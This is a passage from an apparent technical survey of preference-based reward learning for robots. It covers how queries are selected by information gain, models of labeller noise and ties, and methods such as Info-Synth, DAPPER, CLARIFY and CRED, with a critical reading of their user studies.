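4. It also takes the entropy of each probability separately and averages the results, which gives the labeller's uncertainty.
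5. It shows the labeller the pair with the largest difference between the two, and updates its belief after the answer.

In most of the experiments, the program searched 500,000 pairs that it had generated in advance from random actions. Information gain takes about as much computation as volume removal because both need the same predictions.

The candidate rewards can also be neural networks. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) estimates both terms from several separately trained networks, or from one network with parts switched off at random. It selects pairs from a fixed set of recordings.

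The program considers only the next query because finding the best sequence of queries is too hard to compute. In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues argued that choosing one query at a time would still come close to the best sequence, but they withdrew this guarantee in their later paper. The guarantee requires that a query never become more valuable after other answers have come in, and information gain does not always meet that condition. Volume removal has such a guarantee, but only for the amount of volume removed, which is a poor indicator of how well the program learns the reward.

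Bıyık and colleagues tested the new rule on four tasks, with 100 simulated labellers per task. On all four, it gave a more accurate estimate of the reward than volume removal after the same number of queries. The simulated labellers also made fewer errors than with volume removal, especially in the early queries, but only slightly fewer than with random pairs.

*Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) calls information gain standard for preference learning, but it is not always the most efficient rule. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) measures how many queries three rules need to predict 90% of preferences correctly in a simulated human-robot system. Random selection needed about 958, information gain 563, and a newer rule called Boundary Lookahead 413.

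### Did people find the questions easier?

The simulated labellers answered according to the same model that the program used to select queries, and this overlap favours information gain. The ease ratings that Bıyık and colleagues collected from people are therefore a better test. They come from 15 participants in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 in the experiment with a real Fetch robot, which has an arm on a wheeled base.

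For each task, each rule produced 15 of a participant's 30 queries. The queries appeared in random order, and participants did not know which rule produced which query. Before answering, they ranked the relevant features, described in plain language, to help them answer consistently. At the end of the two simulated tasks, they compared two trajectories, one optimal under the reward learned with each rule.

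| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Fetch robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing | Information gain easier (p < 0.005) | Information gain easier (p < 0.005) | Information gain easier (p < 0.005) |
| Pairs that looked the same | Fewer with information gain (p < 0.05) | Fewer with information gain (p < 0.005) | No significant difference |
| Preferred final trajectory | Information gain (p < 0.05) | Information gain (p < 0.05) | Not tested |

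The final preferences matter most because they show that the easier questions did not make the learned reward worse. The researchers left the Fetch robot out of this comparison because computing its optimal trajectories would have taken too long.

The study compares information gain only with volume removal, which is a weak baseline because it led to more errors than random selection in the simulations. The study therefore does not show that people would find pairs chosen by information gain easier to answer than random pairs, and it reports no answer times. Ranking the features beforehand probably made the queries easier under both rules, and people who have not yet thought about what they want may struggle more.

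The test for ease treats the two rules' ratings as coming from separate groups, although the same people rated both. With only 12 or 15 participants, this makes the exact p-values less trustworthy, but the ratings differ in the same direction on all three tasks.

In a separate experiment in the later paper, 15 people trained a Fetch robot with one demonstration and 15 volume removal queries. One participant found it "tricky" to work out what they were being asked. Several also complained about the wait of about 45 seconds while the program generated each query.

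### When the model of the labeller is wrong

The program calculates the labeller's uncertainty from a model of how people answer, usually the Bradley-Terry model, rather than observing it. Bıyık and colleagues name the accuracy of this model as the main limit of their method. For example, the program may well select the query about the gripper and the wine glass, because it has no information showing that the labeller cannot see the gap.

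The program can also overestimate how consistent the labeller is. Suppose it assumes a preference strength of 3 when the real strength is 1. It selects a pair because it calculates that the answer will provide 0.72 bits of information, but the answer provides only 0.16. It then assigns 95% probability to a hypothesis that should get only 73%. After a few such answers, it may assign almost all the probability to the wrong reward.

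One remedy is to learn the labeller's reliability along with the reward. Bıyık and colleagues derive a version of the rule for this, but it needs a new sample of rewards for every candidate level of reliability. Another version takes less computation by treating reliability as one more unknown. Some questions then give information about the labeller's consistency instead of what they want. The researchers also suggest giving the labeller's uncertainty extra weight when questions need to be especially easy, but leave this for later work.

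In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested how much such errors matter. They simulated people making moral choices, such as which of two patients should get a kidney, and compared random queries with BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), a version of information gain.

BALD still learned faster than random queries when the simulated people answered less consistently on close pairs, which is the kind of error that the Bradley-Terry model describes. But it lost this advantage when the program's model of how people decide was badly wrong. For instance, some simulated people followed a decision tree ("if the patient has dependents, then look at the waiting time") while the program modeled them as adding up weighted features. BALD also did no better than random queries, and sometimes worse, when there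 were many features and the person's preferences changed drastically partway through.

A program that chooses queries with a wrong model can collect unrepresentative data. If the model wrongly treats a feature as irrelevant, the program won't favour the pairs that would reveal the mistake. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) finds that this bias depends on how wrong the model is, and that it affects models less when they assume noisier answers. If a designer is unsure how consistent the labellers are, it is therefore safer to assume too little consistency than too much.

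The starting belief can also be wrong. *Asking Smarter Questions* gives the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a mug of coffee, carefully keeping it away from a laptop but mostly ignoring how close it gets to a person. A program that takes its starting belief from these demonstrations may give almost no weight to distance from people, and then has to use its first queries to correct the mistake.

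In the paper's method, the program corrects its belief before asking any questions. It keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it learned about distance to people, and assumes that irrelevant objects, such as an apple on the table, do not matter. It finds the neglected features from how they vary in the demonstrations and uses a language model to identify the irrelevant ones. The pairs with the highest information gain are then those that differ in the neglected features. In simulations with a robot arm, this improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when there were few queries.

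The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that labellers take every feature into account. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot can instead tell the labeller which features to focus on, and the program leaves the others out when it interprets the answer. In a study with people, both the corrected belief and these explanations significantly improved the learned reward, and each worked better when combined with the other. However, the explanations depend on labellers following instructions. For example, someone who sees coffee spill on the laptop may reject that clip even if the robot asked only about distance to people.

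### Info-Synth: pairs that are neither too close nor too far apart

For the robot arm, comparing 0 and 10 metres per second gives slightly more information gain (0.76 bits) than comparing 2.5 and 7.5 (0.74 bits). But a person who wants a moderate speed would then have to choose between an arm that does not move and one that moves very fast. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people also give unreliable answers when two items have too little in common to compare. Their method, Info-Synth, still chooses pairs by information gain but changes the model of how people answer.

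Each item is a point in a space of features, and the labeller has an ideal point $w$. The labeller judges how far each item is from the ideal, and the errors in this judgement grow with the squared distance. The chance of preferring item $p$ to item $q$ is

$$P(p \succ q) = \Phi\left(\frac{\|w-q\|^2 - \|w-p\|^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\|w-q\|^4 + \|w-p\|^4}}\right).$$

Here $\|w-p\|$ is the distance from the ideal to $p$, $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise, and $\Phi$ can be the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The numerator measures how much closer $p$ is to the ideal than the other item is, and the denominator grows as either item gets farther from the ideal.

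The next table applies the formula to someone whose ideal speed is 4 metres per second, with $\sigma_0$ set to 0.3.

| Speeds (m/s) | Squared distances from the ideal | Difference | Chance of choosing the closer one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.81 and 1.21 | 0.4 | 71% |
| 2.5 and 7.5 | 2.25 and 12.25 | 10 | 94% |
| 0 and 10 | 16 and 36 | 20 | 84% |

A model with constant noise uses only the difference between the two values, so it predicts that answers are most reliable for 0 and 10. Info-Synth's model predicts that they are most reliable for the middle pair.

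The formula penalises pairs of very different items only when both items are far from the ideal. If one option is exactly 4 metres per second, the predicted chance of choosing it is 97%, whatever the other speed is.

Info-Synth also constructs its queries directly instead of scoring a large pool of existing pairs. It works as follows.

1. The program calculates the average of its current belief about the ideal point and finds the direction in which it is most uncertain.
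2. It places the two items on opposite sides of the average along that direction. By symmetry, both answers are then equally likely, so the algorithm's uncertainty is at its maximum of one bit.
3. It searches for the distance between the items that makes the labeller's own uncertainty as low as possible.

The two items should be a moderate distance apart. If they are too close together, the labeller cannot choose reliably, and if they are too far apart, both are a long way from the ideal.

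Constructing a pair works when the program can produce any item, for instance by changing the settings of a robot's controller. With a fixed collection, it must instead find an existing pair that resembles the constructed one. Replacing each constructed item with the nearest one in the collection can ruin the query, because the new pair may have a different midpoint or differ in the wrong features. Nadagouda and colleagues propose two other methods. Pair M-dist estimates how much information is lost by moving away from the constructed pair in each direction. Pair Opt-dist is an approximation that takes less computation when items have many features, and it checks whether a pair has roughly the right midpoint and difference. The program uses either method to make a shortlist, then calculates the information gain only for those pairs.

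The researchers tested the method in three settings:

- **Artificial items.** With four features and almost no noise, Info-Synth did about as well as an earlier method for constructing queries. With more noise it did clearly better, although the earlier method was not designed for this response model. In a fixed collection with ten features, Pair M-dist matched a full search of the pool in less time.
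- **Summaries of Reddit posts.** The program chose among comparisons that three people had already made, between 837 and 1,874 per person. Pair Opt-dist predicted their preferences about as well as a full search and selected queries much faster.
- **A wheeled robot following a path.** The program tuned three settings that control how strongly the robot corrects its position and direction. Info-Synth had the lowest tracking error in all four comparisons, though a search of a pool sometimes came close.

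These results support constructing queries as a way to save computation, but they are much weaker evidence that the new response model describes people. The Reddit labels are the only human answers in the study, and no person answered a newly constructed query. The simulated labeller in the wheeled-robot test compared tracking errors and became more reliable as the difference between them grew, so that test did not include the unreliability that the model is meant to capture.

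The model also has no limit on how small a difference people can notice. Its prediction depends only on the ratio of the two distances, so multiplying both by the same number changes nothing. The program therefore moves the two items closer together as it becomes more certain of the ideal point. Nadagouda and colleagues roughly estimate that, with a single feature, each item is about one standard deviation from the average. Once the program has narrowed the robot arm's ideal speed to 5 metres per second, give or take 0.1, Info-Synth will ask the labeller to choose between about 4.9 and 5.1. For a labeller whose ideal is 5.05, the model predicts a correct answer 95% of the time.

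Under the Bradley-Terry model, with the rewards used earlier for the arm, every query left at that stage would yield less than a hundredth of a bit of information, and a program that weighs this information against the effort of asking would stop asking. A designer who uses Info-Synth should set a minimum difference between the items, based on the differences labellers can see.

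## Producing trajectories that a person can tell apart

A selection rule can only choose among trajectories that the program has. If the robot arm has never moved slower than 4.9 or faster than 5.1 metres per second, even the pair with the highest information gain will look like the same movement. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *CLARIFY* when they tested a method for selecting pairs from existing recordings. Their simulated labeller skipped close pairs, and on several tasks they had to switch to better recordings to keep every method from failing.

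### Why one policy produces near-copies

In the usual training loop, the program adjusts the policy after each batch of answers and continues training from there, so each version behaves much like the one before. Kadokawa and colleagues call this *policy bias*.

Suppose a walking robot has learned to crouch at 29 centimetres, and the reward model begins to score a taller posture higher. The next version walks at 31 centimetres and the one after that at 33. The labeller sees clips from consecutive versions and answers "can't decide", so the reward model learns nothing and the policy is unlikely to change much further.

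Training also narrows behaviour, because a policy that maximises the reward model repeats whatever currently scores highest. *PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) gives an example in which an agent moves around a flat map. After four queries, the reward model favoured the upper left of the map. After 20 queries, an agent trained with QPA, a method that asks about the agent's most recent behaviour, was still in that area, although the true reward was higher elsewhere. By then, a group of three agents trained to behave differently from each other had found the better region.

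Driss and colleagues tried using several agents with separate reward models, without explicitly rewarding the agents for differing. The reward models turned out nearly alike, and the agents did about as well as a single QPA agent. The researchers concluded that the program has to reward differences explicitly to make the agents spread out.

### DAPPER: a new policy for every batch

Kadokawa and colleagues' method, DAPPER, avoids policy bias by starting again from scratch. It repeats the following steps.

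1. The program trains a new policy from random initial settings and stores it with the earlier ones.
2. It makes ten queries, each pairing a clip of the new policy with a clip of an earlier one.
3. The labeller chooses a clip or answers "can't decide".
4. The program fits the reward model to the answers that express a preference.
5. It uses all the answers to train a *discriminator*, a network that estimates the chance that the labeller can decide between two trajectories.

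The next policy then trains on a combined reward:

$$r = (1-\beta)\,R^H + \beta\,R^D, \qquad \beta = 0.6.$$

$R^H$ is the reward model's score. $R^D$ is the discriminator's estimate of whether the labeller could decide between the new trajectory so far and one from an earlier policy, averaged over all the earlier policies. A policy earns reward for doing what the labeller seems to want and for producing trajectories that are easy to compare with earlier ones.

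The discriminator also helps choose the earlier policy for each query. The chance of choosing a policy is proportional to $\exp(\alpha D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate and $\alpha$ is 0.001. Since $D$ lies between 0 and 1, one policy is at most about 0.1% more likely to be chosen than another, so the choice is practically random. Larger values of $\alpha$ produced more queries that the labeller could decide, but they also concentrated the queries on the most obvious comparisons, and learning became less efficient. At the published settings, most of the discriminator's effect presumably comes through $R^D$.

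DAPPER also removes differences that the labeller does not need to judge. Every policy has to walk forwards at about 1 metre per second without turning, drifting sideways or colliding with anything. It may break each of these limits on at most 10 of the 128 steps in an episode. The labeller can then concentrate on posture or gait, which are harder to express as a formula. Designers can use limits like these without the rest of the method.

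### How many queries did DAPPER save?

A simulated labeller answered the queries in the main tests. The target was a level body at a height of 45 centimetres, and a run succeeded when the policy's error fell below 0.02. On the error scale described earlier, an error of 0.02 corresponds to a level body about 1 centimetre too high or too low.

Kadokawa and colleagues compared DAPPER with a standard single-policy method and two improved versions of it, SURF and PEBBLE. SURF uses the reward model's high-confidence predictions as answers to queries. PEBBLE has the agent explore widely before the first query and rescores old recordings whenever the reward model changes.

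The researchers report that DAPPER needed the fewest queries, in the hundreds, or about a tenth as many as earlier methods. They stopped every run at 2,000 queries and recorded unsuccessful runs as 2,000, so the real saving may be larger.

The difference was greatest when the simulated labeller could decide only pairs at least 0.4 apart, a condition under which single-policy training failed to reach the target. The largest possible error in this test is about 0.7, so the labeller could decide only if one robot was far from the target and the other fairly close. Consecutive versions of one policy rarely differ that much. A version of DAPPER without $R^D$ needed over three times as many queries as the full method, which suggests that training from scratch alone is not enough.

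DAPPER needs fewer queries than the standard method only partly because its questions are easier. When the researchers set the threshold to zero, so that the labeller could decide every pair, DAPPER still needed fewer queries because it tried more varied behaviour. When they raised the threshold well above the range they had observed in people, DAPPER failed too.

The method also worked with GPT-5 as the labeller. With up to 1,000 queries, the best policies had an average error of 0.005, compared with 0.318 for the standard method. An error of 0.318 is equivalent to a level robot standing 18 centimetres too high or too low.

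No person has trained a robot with DAPPER in these experiments, since the five participants described earlier only judged clips of finished policies.

Because DAPPER trains from scratch, each round lasted 13 to 14 minutes on one graphics card, of which the labeller would have needed only about 70 seconds to answer the ten queries. At that rate, 200 queries would take about four and a half hours, including 23 minutes of answering. The standard method keeps its old policy, so it can train for less time per round, but even at the best of the three settings tested it took about twice as long as DAPPER in total because it needed many more rounds. With DAPPER, however, the labeller would have to wait between rounds or come back later, whereas in Christiano and colleagues' system training and labelling run at the same time.

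### Can a reward for being distinguishable lead a policy astray?

$R^D$ rewards a policy for being easy to judge, whether the judgement is favourable or unfavourable. For example, a robot crouching at 25 centimetres is easy to distinguish from one in nearly the right posture. Only $R^H$ rewards the right posture.

At first, the two parts of the reward mostly agree. Early policies are poor, so a good one is easy to distinguish from nearly all of them. Once the program has stored several good policies, another equally good one receives less reward from $R^D$.

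Suppose both scores range from 0 to 1. A nearly perfect walk scores 0.9 for preference and 0.5 for distinguishability, and a somewhat worse walk scores 0.7 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.6$, distinguishability has a weight of 0.6 and preference 0.4, so the totals are 0.66 and 0.76 and training favours the worse walk. After the queries are finished, a designer can train a final policy on $R^H$ alone.

Kadokawa and colleagues found that too large a $\beta$ slowed progress towards the target. They also tried rewarding a policy simply for having different features from earlier ones. This gave even the strictest labeller enough pairs it could decide between, but the extra exploration again made it harder to settle on the target.

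Driss and colleagues use a safeguard. Their method, PB², trains three agents at the same time. One of them, the anchor, only maximises the reward model. Each of the others can earn an additional reward of

$$\lambda \log q(i \mid s),$$

where $q(i \mid s)$ is the probability that a network assigns to agent $i$ after seeing only the state $s$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight. This is highest when the state reveals which agent was there. An agent receives it only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's. The program also suspends it for a while after each update of the reward model so that the agents can first adapt to the new answers. A designer can then deploy the anchor, which has no incentive to be different.

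The researchers tested PB² with a simulated labeller that answered at random when the returns of two trajectories were within 10% of each other. On a walking task, PB² reached a return of about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. With a labeller that never made mistakes, PB² and QPA did about equally well on the simulated robots. PB²'s advantage on these tasks therefore seems to come mainly from queries with clearer answers. On the map task with a perfect labeller, PB² was well ahead of QPA after four queries but slightly behind after ten.

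No people took part, and a person may struggle to tell apart a pair that the network separates easily. The network's inputs are numbers such as joint angles, which may be hard to see in a clip. If two agents both come within 10% of the anchor's return, the reward model scores them nearly equally. The labeller will have a clear preference only if the reward model is wrong about at least one of them, although that is also when an answer is most useful.

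### Clearer pairs without new policies

A program that plans ahead produces varied trajectories as a by-product. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) train a network to predict how the robot will move. To plan, the program uses these predictions to simulate many sequences of actions, keeps the best, simulates variations on them and repeats this several times. The trajectories from the last round are all similar, so comparing them could produce unreliable answers. Liu and colleagues therefore save trajectories from every round, including poor ones, and choose pairs by information gain.

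This takes almost no extra computation, and the robot does not have to perform the movements. But the researchers used only a simulated labeller, which made no mistakes and skipped close pairs. They did not test whether the saved trajectories were easier to compare. The program also has to learn the robot's dynamics first, which took 1,000 to 5,000 trajectories in their experiments.

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looks for visible movement in the agent's recent recordings, using a selection rule designed for robot arms.

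1. The program draws pairs of segments at random and measures how much the gripper moves in each segment.
2. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the most movement.
3. It finds the main direction of movement in each segment and selects the pairs whose directions differ most.

The labeller is then less likely to see two clips in which the arm hardly moves, or two in which it reaches for an apple in the same way. The third step uses principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the positions vary most but not which way the gripper moved along it. The published formula can therefore treat two identical movements as opposites. A designer who uses the formula should first orient each direction from the start of the segment to its end.

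SENIOR also rewards the agent for visiting places that are common in the comparison data but that it has rarely visited since. This adds more behaviour relevant to the task to the pool of recordings. The reward's weight starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training.

On six simulated tasks, such as opening a door or window, the better of two versions of SENIOR averaged a 97% success rate, compared with 70% for the best competing method. For door locking, SENIOR came close to 100% with 250 answers, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more. Selecting for movement and rewarding exploration each helped on its own.

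The simulated labeller in these tests always preferred the segment with the higher true reward, however small the difference. No comparison was hard for this labeller, so easier comparisons cannot explain SENIOR's gains, which must come from more informative segments and better exploration. Performance fell sharply when the researchers made 10% of the answers wrong, so mistakes on hard pairs would hurt performance. However, they did not test whether people make fewer mistakes on SENIOR's pairs.

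The rule also doesn't prevent pairs of different movements that are equally good or bad, and it would be a poor choice for a task that requires the gripper to stay still.

### Learning which pairs are clear

CLARIFY learns which pairs are clear from the labeller's answers. A network called an encoder summarises each segment as a point with 16 coordinates. During training, the program moves two points apart if the labeller could choose between the segments and closer together if the labeller skipped the pair.

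With few answers, this rule alone tends to overfit, and it ignores which segment won. CLARIFY therefore adds a second rule. Take two queries with clear answers, and let $z_+$ and $z_-$ be the winner and loser of one, and $z'_+$ and $z'_-$ those of the other. Training favours positions for which

$$\|z_+ - z'_+\| + \|z_- - z'_-\| < \|z_+ - z'_-\| + \|z'_+ - z_-\|.$$

Preferred trajectories therefore end up near each other, as do rejected ones. Each clear answer can be paired with every other clear answer, so 100 answers give 4,950 pairs to learn from.

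To choose new queries, the program finds the distances between trajectories at which the labeller could usually decide. It draws more pairs at those distances, then keeps the ones on which several reward models disagree most.

Mu and colleagues tested this mainly with a simulated labeller that skipped a pair of segments if their total rewards differed by less than half the average segment's total reward. The table shows the share of queries that this labeller could answer.

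| Task | CLARIFY | Standard reward model | Selection by disagreement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 47% | 32% |
| Hammering a nail | 63% | 50% | 13% |
| Sweeping an object into place | 69% | 37% | 26% |
| Walking | 47% | 36% | 16% |

Selecting pairs by disagreement, as Christiano and colleagues did, produced the fewest clear answers on every task. On the hammering task, however, it led to a 15% success rate, compared with less than 1% for the standard reward model and 27% for CLARIFY. A few answers to well-chosen questions can therefore improve a robot's performance more than many answers to easy ones.

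Another test supports this. When the program selected only the pairs most likely to be clear, success fell from 78% to 61% on the dial task and from 68% to 49% on the sweeping task. Mu and colleagues think that these pairs were too similar to each other to teach the reward model much.

Human labellers also judged pairs from a walking robot, with 100 queries per run and three runs for each method. They could answer 63% of CLARIFY's queries, compared with 53% for disagreement alone, and their answers matched the true reward 87% of the time, compared with 67%. Agents trained on the answers to CLARIFY's queries earned a return of 421, compared with 266 for disagreement alone. The labellers were the researchers, who knew the tasks and followed written criteria, so the results may not apply to people new to the task.

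The encoder needs some answers before it is useful, and the program chooses the first batch of queries at random, so early queries are no easier to answer than usual. The program retrains the encoder after each batch but trains the robot's policy only once, at the end.

### CRED: changing the environment

Two different preferences can lead to the same behaviour in some environments. Suppose a delivery robot has to learn whether its user wants the shortest route or wants to avoid asphalt. If the shortest route is paved entirely in brick, it is the best route in both cases. If part of it were asphalt, avoiding asphalt would require a detour, and the user could see the difference between the two routes on a map.

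In *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the program makes such changes in simulation. The paper assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as route length and the distance travelled on each surface. For each query, the program takes the following steps.

1. It proposes an environment, for instance by changing the surface of some roads or the positions of objects on a table.
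2. It draws possible sets of weights from its current belief and keeps those that differ most from each other.
3. For each set of weights, it plans the trajectory that would be best if those weights were correct.
4. It calculates the information gain of every pair of these trajectories.
5. It uses the results to propose a better environment, and after several attempts shows the labeller the best pair it has found.

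Tung and colleagues first tested CRED with ten simulated users. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the learned and true rewards, where 1 is a perfect match. CRED reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a table and 0.906 for delivering food. Accuracy was lower or improved more slowly when the program kept the environment fixed or stopped planning for different sets of weights.

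In a user study, 25 people answered queries about the table and delivery tasks. Each person used CRED and two other methods in random order. One of the other methods showed random trajectories in random environments, and the second trained a policy on the program's average estimate of the reward and added random variations. Participants saw each trajectory as arrows drawn over a picture of the scene and chose the one they preferred. Afterwards, they rated how easy it was to choose and filled in the NASA Task Load Index.

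The table gives medians, with the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the results) in brackets. The workload scores are evidently on a shorter scale than the usual 0 to 100, and lower scores are better.

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of choosing (1 to 7) | 6.0 (1.75) | 4.5 (3.75) | 5.0 (2.00) |
| Workload | 1.83 (1.33) | 2.67 (1.92) | 2.33 (1.00) |
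| Reward accuracy, table task | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.08) | 0.51 (0.88) |
| Reward accuracy, delivery task | 0.78 (0.25) | 0.57 (0.21) | 0.38 (0.59) |

Tung and colleagues report that CRED was significantly better in every comparison except one. On the table task, the difference in reward accuracy between CRED and random trajectories was not significant, despite the large gap between the medians. A few participants had very different results from the rest, perhaps because they did not follow the instructions.

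This evidence is stronger than that for the other methods in this section, because people who had not designed the method found its queries easier and taught the program a more accurate reward. Participants did not try CRED with a fixed environment, so the evidence does not show which part of it made the queries easier. The random trajectories were also hard to interpret because they did not have to reach the goal. They were still competitive with CRED on the delivery task in simulation, so testing only with a simulated labeller would not have revealed their main drawback.

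Participants in the study were also told what to prefer, so they did not have to work out their own preferences. On the table task, they had to keep the robot away from electronics. On the delivery task, they had to avoid asphalt, and they knew that grass might use more energy. The accuracy scores assume that a metre of asphalt is 2.5 times as bad as a metre of grass, but participants received only verbal instructions. Some of the apparent errors on the delivery task may therefore be reasonable differences of opinion.

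CRED takes a lot of computation because it plans several trajectories in each environment it considers. If planning means training a policy, as in the spacecraft task, a single query can require many training runs. The designer also needs a simulator with settings that CRED can change, and a list of features that covers what the labeller cares about. If the labeller dislikes steep hills but the list contains only distance and surface, changing the road surface will not reveal that dislike.

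## Letting the labeller answer "about equal" or skip

Even when the program produces varied trajectories and chooses pairs carefully, some pairs will be too close for the labeller to pick a better one. How the labeller handles these pairs depends on which answers the designer allows.

In a *forced choice*, the labeller has to pick one of the clips, so they guess when the pair is close. A *tie option* lets them answer "about equal" instead, and the program learns from that answer. Bıyık and colleagues call a query with this option a *weak preference query*. A *skip button* lets the labeller decline to answer, and the program normally discards the query. Christiano and colleagues' interface offered both a tie and a skip ("can't tell").

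Forced choice is the easiest design to program. The Bradley-Terry model has only two outcomes, and many learning methods store each answer as a winner and a loser. *PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains simulated robots on pairs of a preferred and a rejected segment, which leaves no room for a tie. This causes no difficulty there because the labels come from a program with access to each segment's true quality. But when a person guesses, the guess looks the same in the data as a firm preference. Guesses would average out if people answered the same question many times, but each question is usually asked only once.

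### The weak preference model

Bıyık and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model with a threshold $\delta$, the smallest difference in reward that the labeller can perceive. The chances of the three answers are

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\delta - (R(A)-R(B))\right)}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\delta - (R(B)-R(A))\right)},$$

$$P(\text{about equal}) = \left(\exp(2\delta)-1\right)P(A)\,P(B).$$

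If $A$ is better by exactly $\delta$, the labeller chooses it half the time. If $\delta$ is zero, the labeller never answers "about equal", and the formulas reduce to the Bradley-Terry model.

Bıyık and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1 in their main simulations. At that threshold, a labeller who compares two equally good trajectories answers "about equal" 46% of the time and chooses each one 27% of the time. The table shows what happens when one trajectory is better.

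| Preference strength | Chooses the better one | Chooses the worse one | "About equal" | Wrong answers under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31% | 23% | 46% | 45% |
| 1 | 50% | 12% | 38% | 27% |
| 2 | 73% | 5% | 22% | 12% |
| 3 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Every row has fewer wrong answers, partly because the labeller states fewer preferences and partly because those preferences are more accurate. At a strength of 1, the labeller states a preference on 62 out of 100 queries and gets 50 (81%) right, compared with 73% under forced choice.

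The model is less convincing for clips that look the same. It predicts that someone who watches the same recording twice will still choose one over the other 54% of the time, though most people would presumably answer "about equal".

### What the program learns from a tie

An answer of "about equal" is evidence that two rewards are close. Suppose the program assigns a 50% probability to $A$ and $B$ having equal rewards and 50% to $A$'s reward being higher by 3. An answer of "about equal" raises the probability that the rewards are equal to 82%, while a discarded skip leaves it at 50%. Averaged over all possible answers, the query provides 0.31 bits of information with a tie option and 0.21 bits when the labeller must pick one.

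A tie cannot show which trajectory is better. If the program is instead deciding between "$A$ is better by 3" and "$B$ is better by 3", both hypotheses predict a tie 10% of the time, so a tie does not favour either one. On average, the query still provides slightly more information than under forced choice (0.77 bits compared with 0.72), because the preferences the labeller does state are more reliable when "about equal" is an option.

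Christiano and colleagues record a tie as half a vote for each clip, which needs no threshold. Like the weak preference model, this penalises the reward model least when the two rewards are equal, but it pulls them together less strongly. When the rewards differ by 2, the penalty is 0.43 higher than when they are equal, compared with 0.74 higher under the weak preference model with $\delta = 1$.

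Bıyık and colleagues tested the tie option on simulated labellers with 100 different rewards. It consistently reduced wrong answers, and the program learned faster than under forced choice. The faster learning could have come from the fewer errors or from the information in the ties, so the researchers ran a second experiment. They compared a program that learned from the ties with one that ignored them and removed those pairs from the pool, as a skip button would. Learning from the ties gave better results on the driving, tossing and robot arm tasks and made very little difference on the fourth, an abstract linear system.

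These simulated labellers followed the program's own formulas, and the people in Bıyık and colleagues' user study had to pick the option they preferred, so neither test shows whether people would use "about equal" as the model predicts.

### When the clips look identical

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, added a skip button because people had trouble answering their queries. Their method trains a reward model on earlier tasks so it needs few answers to learn a new one. Like Christiano and colleagues, they selected pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed. With simulated labellers, this improved performance on some tasks and made no difference on others. But the two clips often looked identical to people because the robot's joints were in only slightly different positions.

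Hejna and Sadigh added the skip button, had the program choose more pairs at random, and let the robot train longer between rounds of questions. People then skipped fairly few queries. Because the researchers made all these changes together, and a single expert answered the queries in the main experiment, we can't tell how much the skip button helped.

An expert teaching a robot arm to close a door and a window skipped fewer queries with Hejna and Sadigh's method than with PEBBLE, and gave answers that matched the true reward more often. Hejna and Sadigh suggest that the reward model's earlier training led the robot to handle objects, which made its behaviours easier to tell apart. A designer who sees many skips should therefore check whether the trajectories are hard to tell apart before blaming the labeller.

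Four people also used the method to teach a simulated arm to reach a target, giving 48 answers each. Performance began to decline once fewer than about 75% of a person's answers matched the true reward. Forcing people to guess can push accuracy below that level. Suppose a labeller can decide 60 out of 100 pairs and gets 90% of those right. If they have to guess on the other 40, they will get about 74 of the 100 right. If they can skip those 40, the program receives only 60 answers, but 90% of them are right.

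Four people on one task are too few to establish 75% as a general limit. But the result is consistent with Lee and colleagues' tests on simulated labellers, in which learning algorithms performed better with ties and skips than with wrong answers.

Labellers still spend time viewing the pairs they skip. Kadokawa and colleagues' participants averaged seven seconds per query and skipped 60% of the closest pairs. At those rates, a labeller would spend nearly 12 minutes on 100 of the closest pairs and produce 40 preferences, or one every 17.5 seconds. Hejna and Sadigh counted skipped queries towards the total budget. If a study leaves them out, a method that asks many close questions will look more efficient than it is.

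### Asking people to avoid ties

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) instead asked labellers to avoid ties so that every query would produce a preference. Their method starts with a rough reward, such as one based on the distance between the gripper and the object, and learns a correction from the labellers' answers.

Five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, answering with the left and right arrow keys. The program issued 400 queries in batches of 20. The interface showed each clip's total reward above it, but only as a "soft reference", because people do not judge behaviour by total reward alone.

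The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than it did with PEBBLE. But Cao and colleagues compared two learning methods, not two ways of asking questions, so the result is not evidence that discouraging ties helps. The robot's success rate also doesn't show how often the volunteers simply chose the clip with the higher number.

A labeller who can't see a difference and has been asked not to answer "equal" could simply choose the option with the higher displayed reward. The program would then learn from that reward rather than from the person's judgement, much as it does with a simulated labeller. In real use, the designer has no true reward to display. They could display the reward model's current estimate instead, but labellers who relied on it would confirm the model's mistakes.

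### Equally good, or impossible to compare?

Suppose one car arrives early after passing very close to a cyclist, and another arrives late but keeps its distance. A labeller may be unable to choose, even though they would not call the two drives equally good. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, therefore separate *indifference* from *incomparability*. The labeller in their framework has four possible answers:

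- the first trajectory is better
- the second trajectory is better
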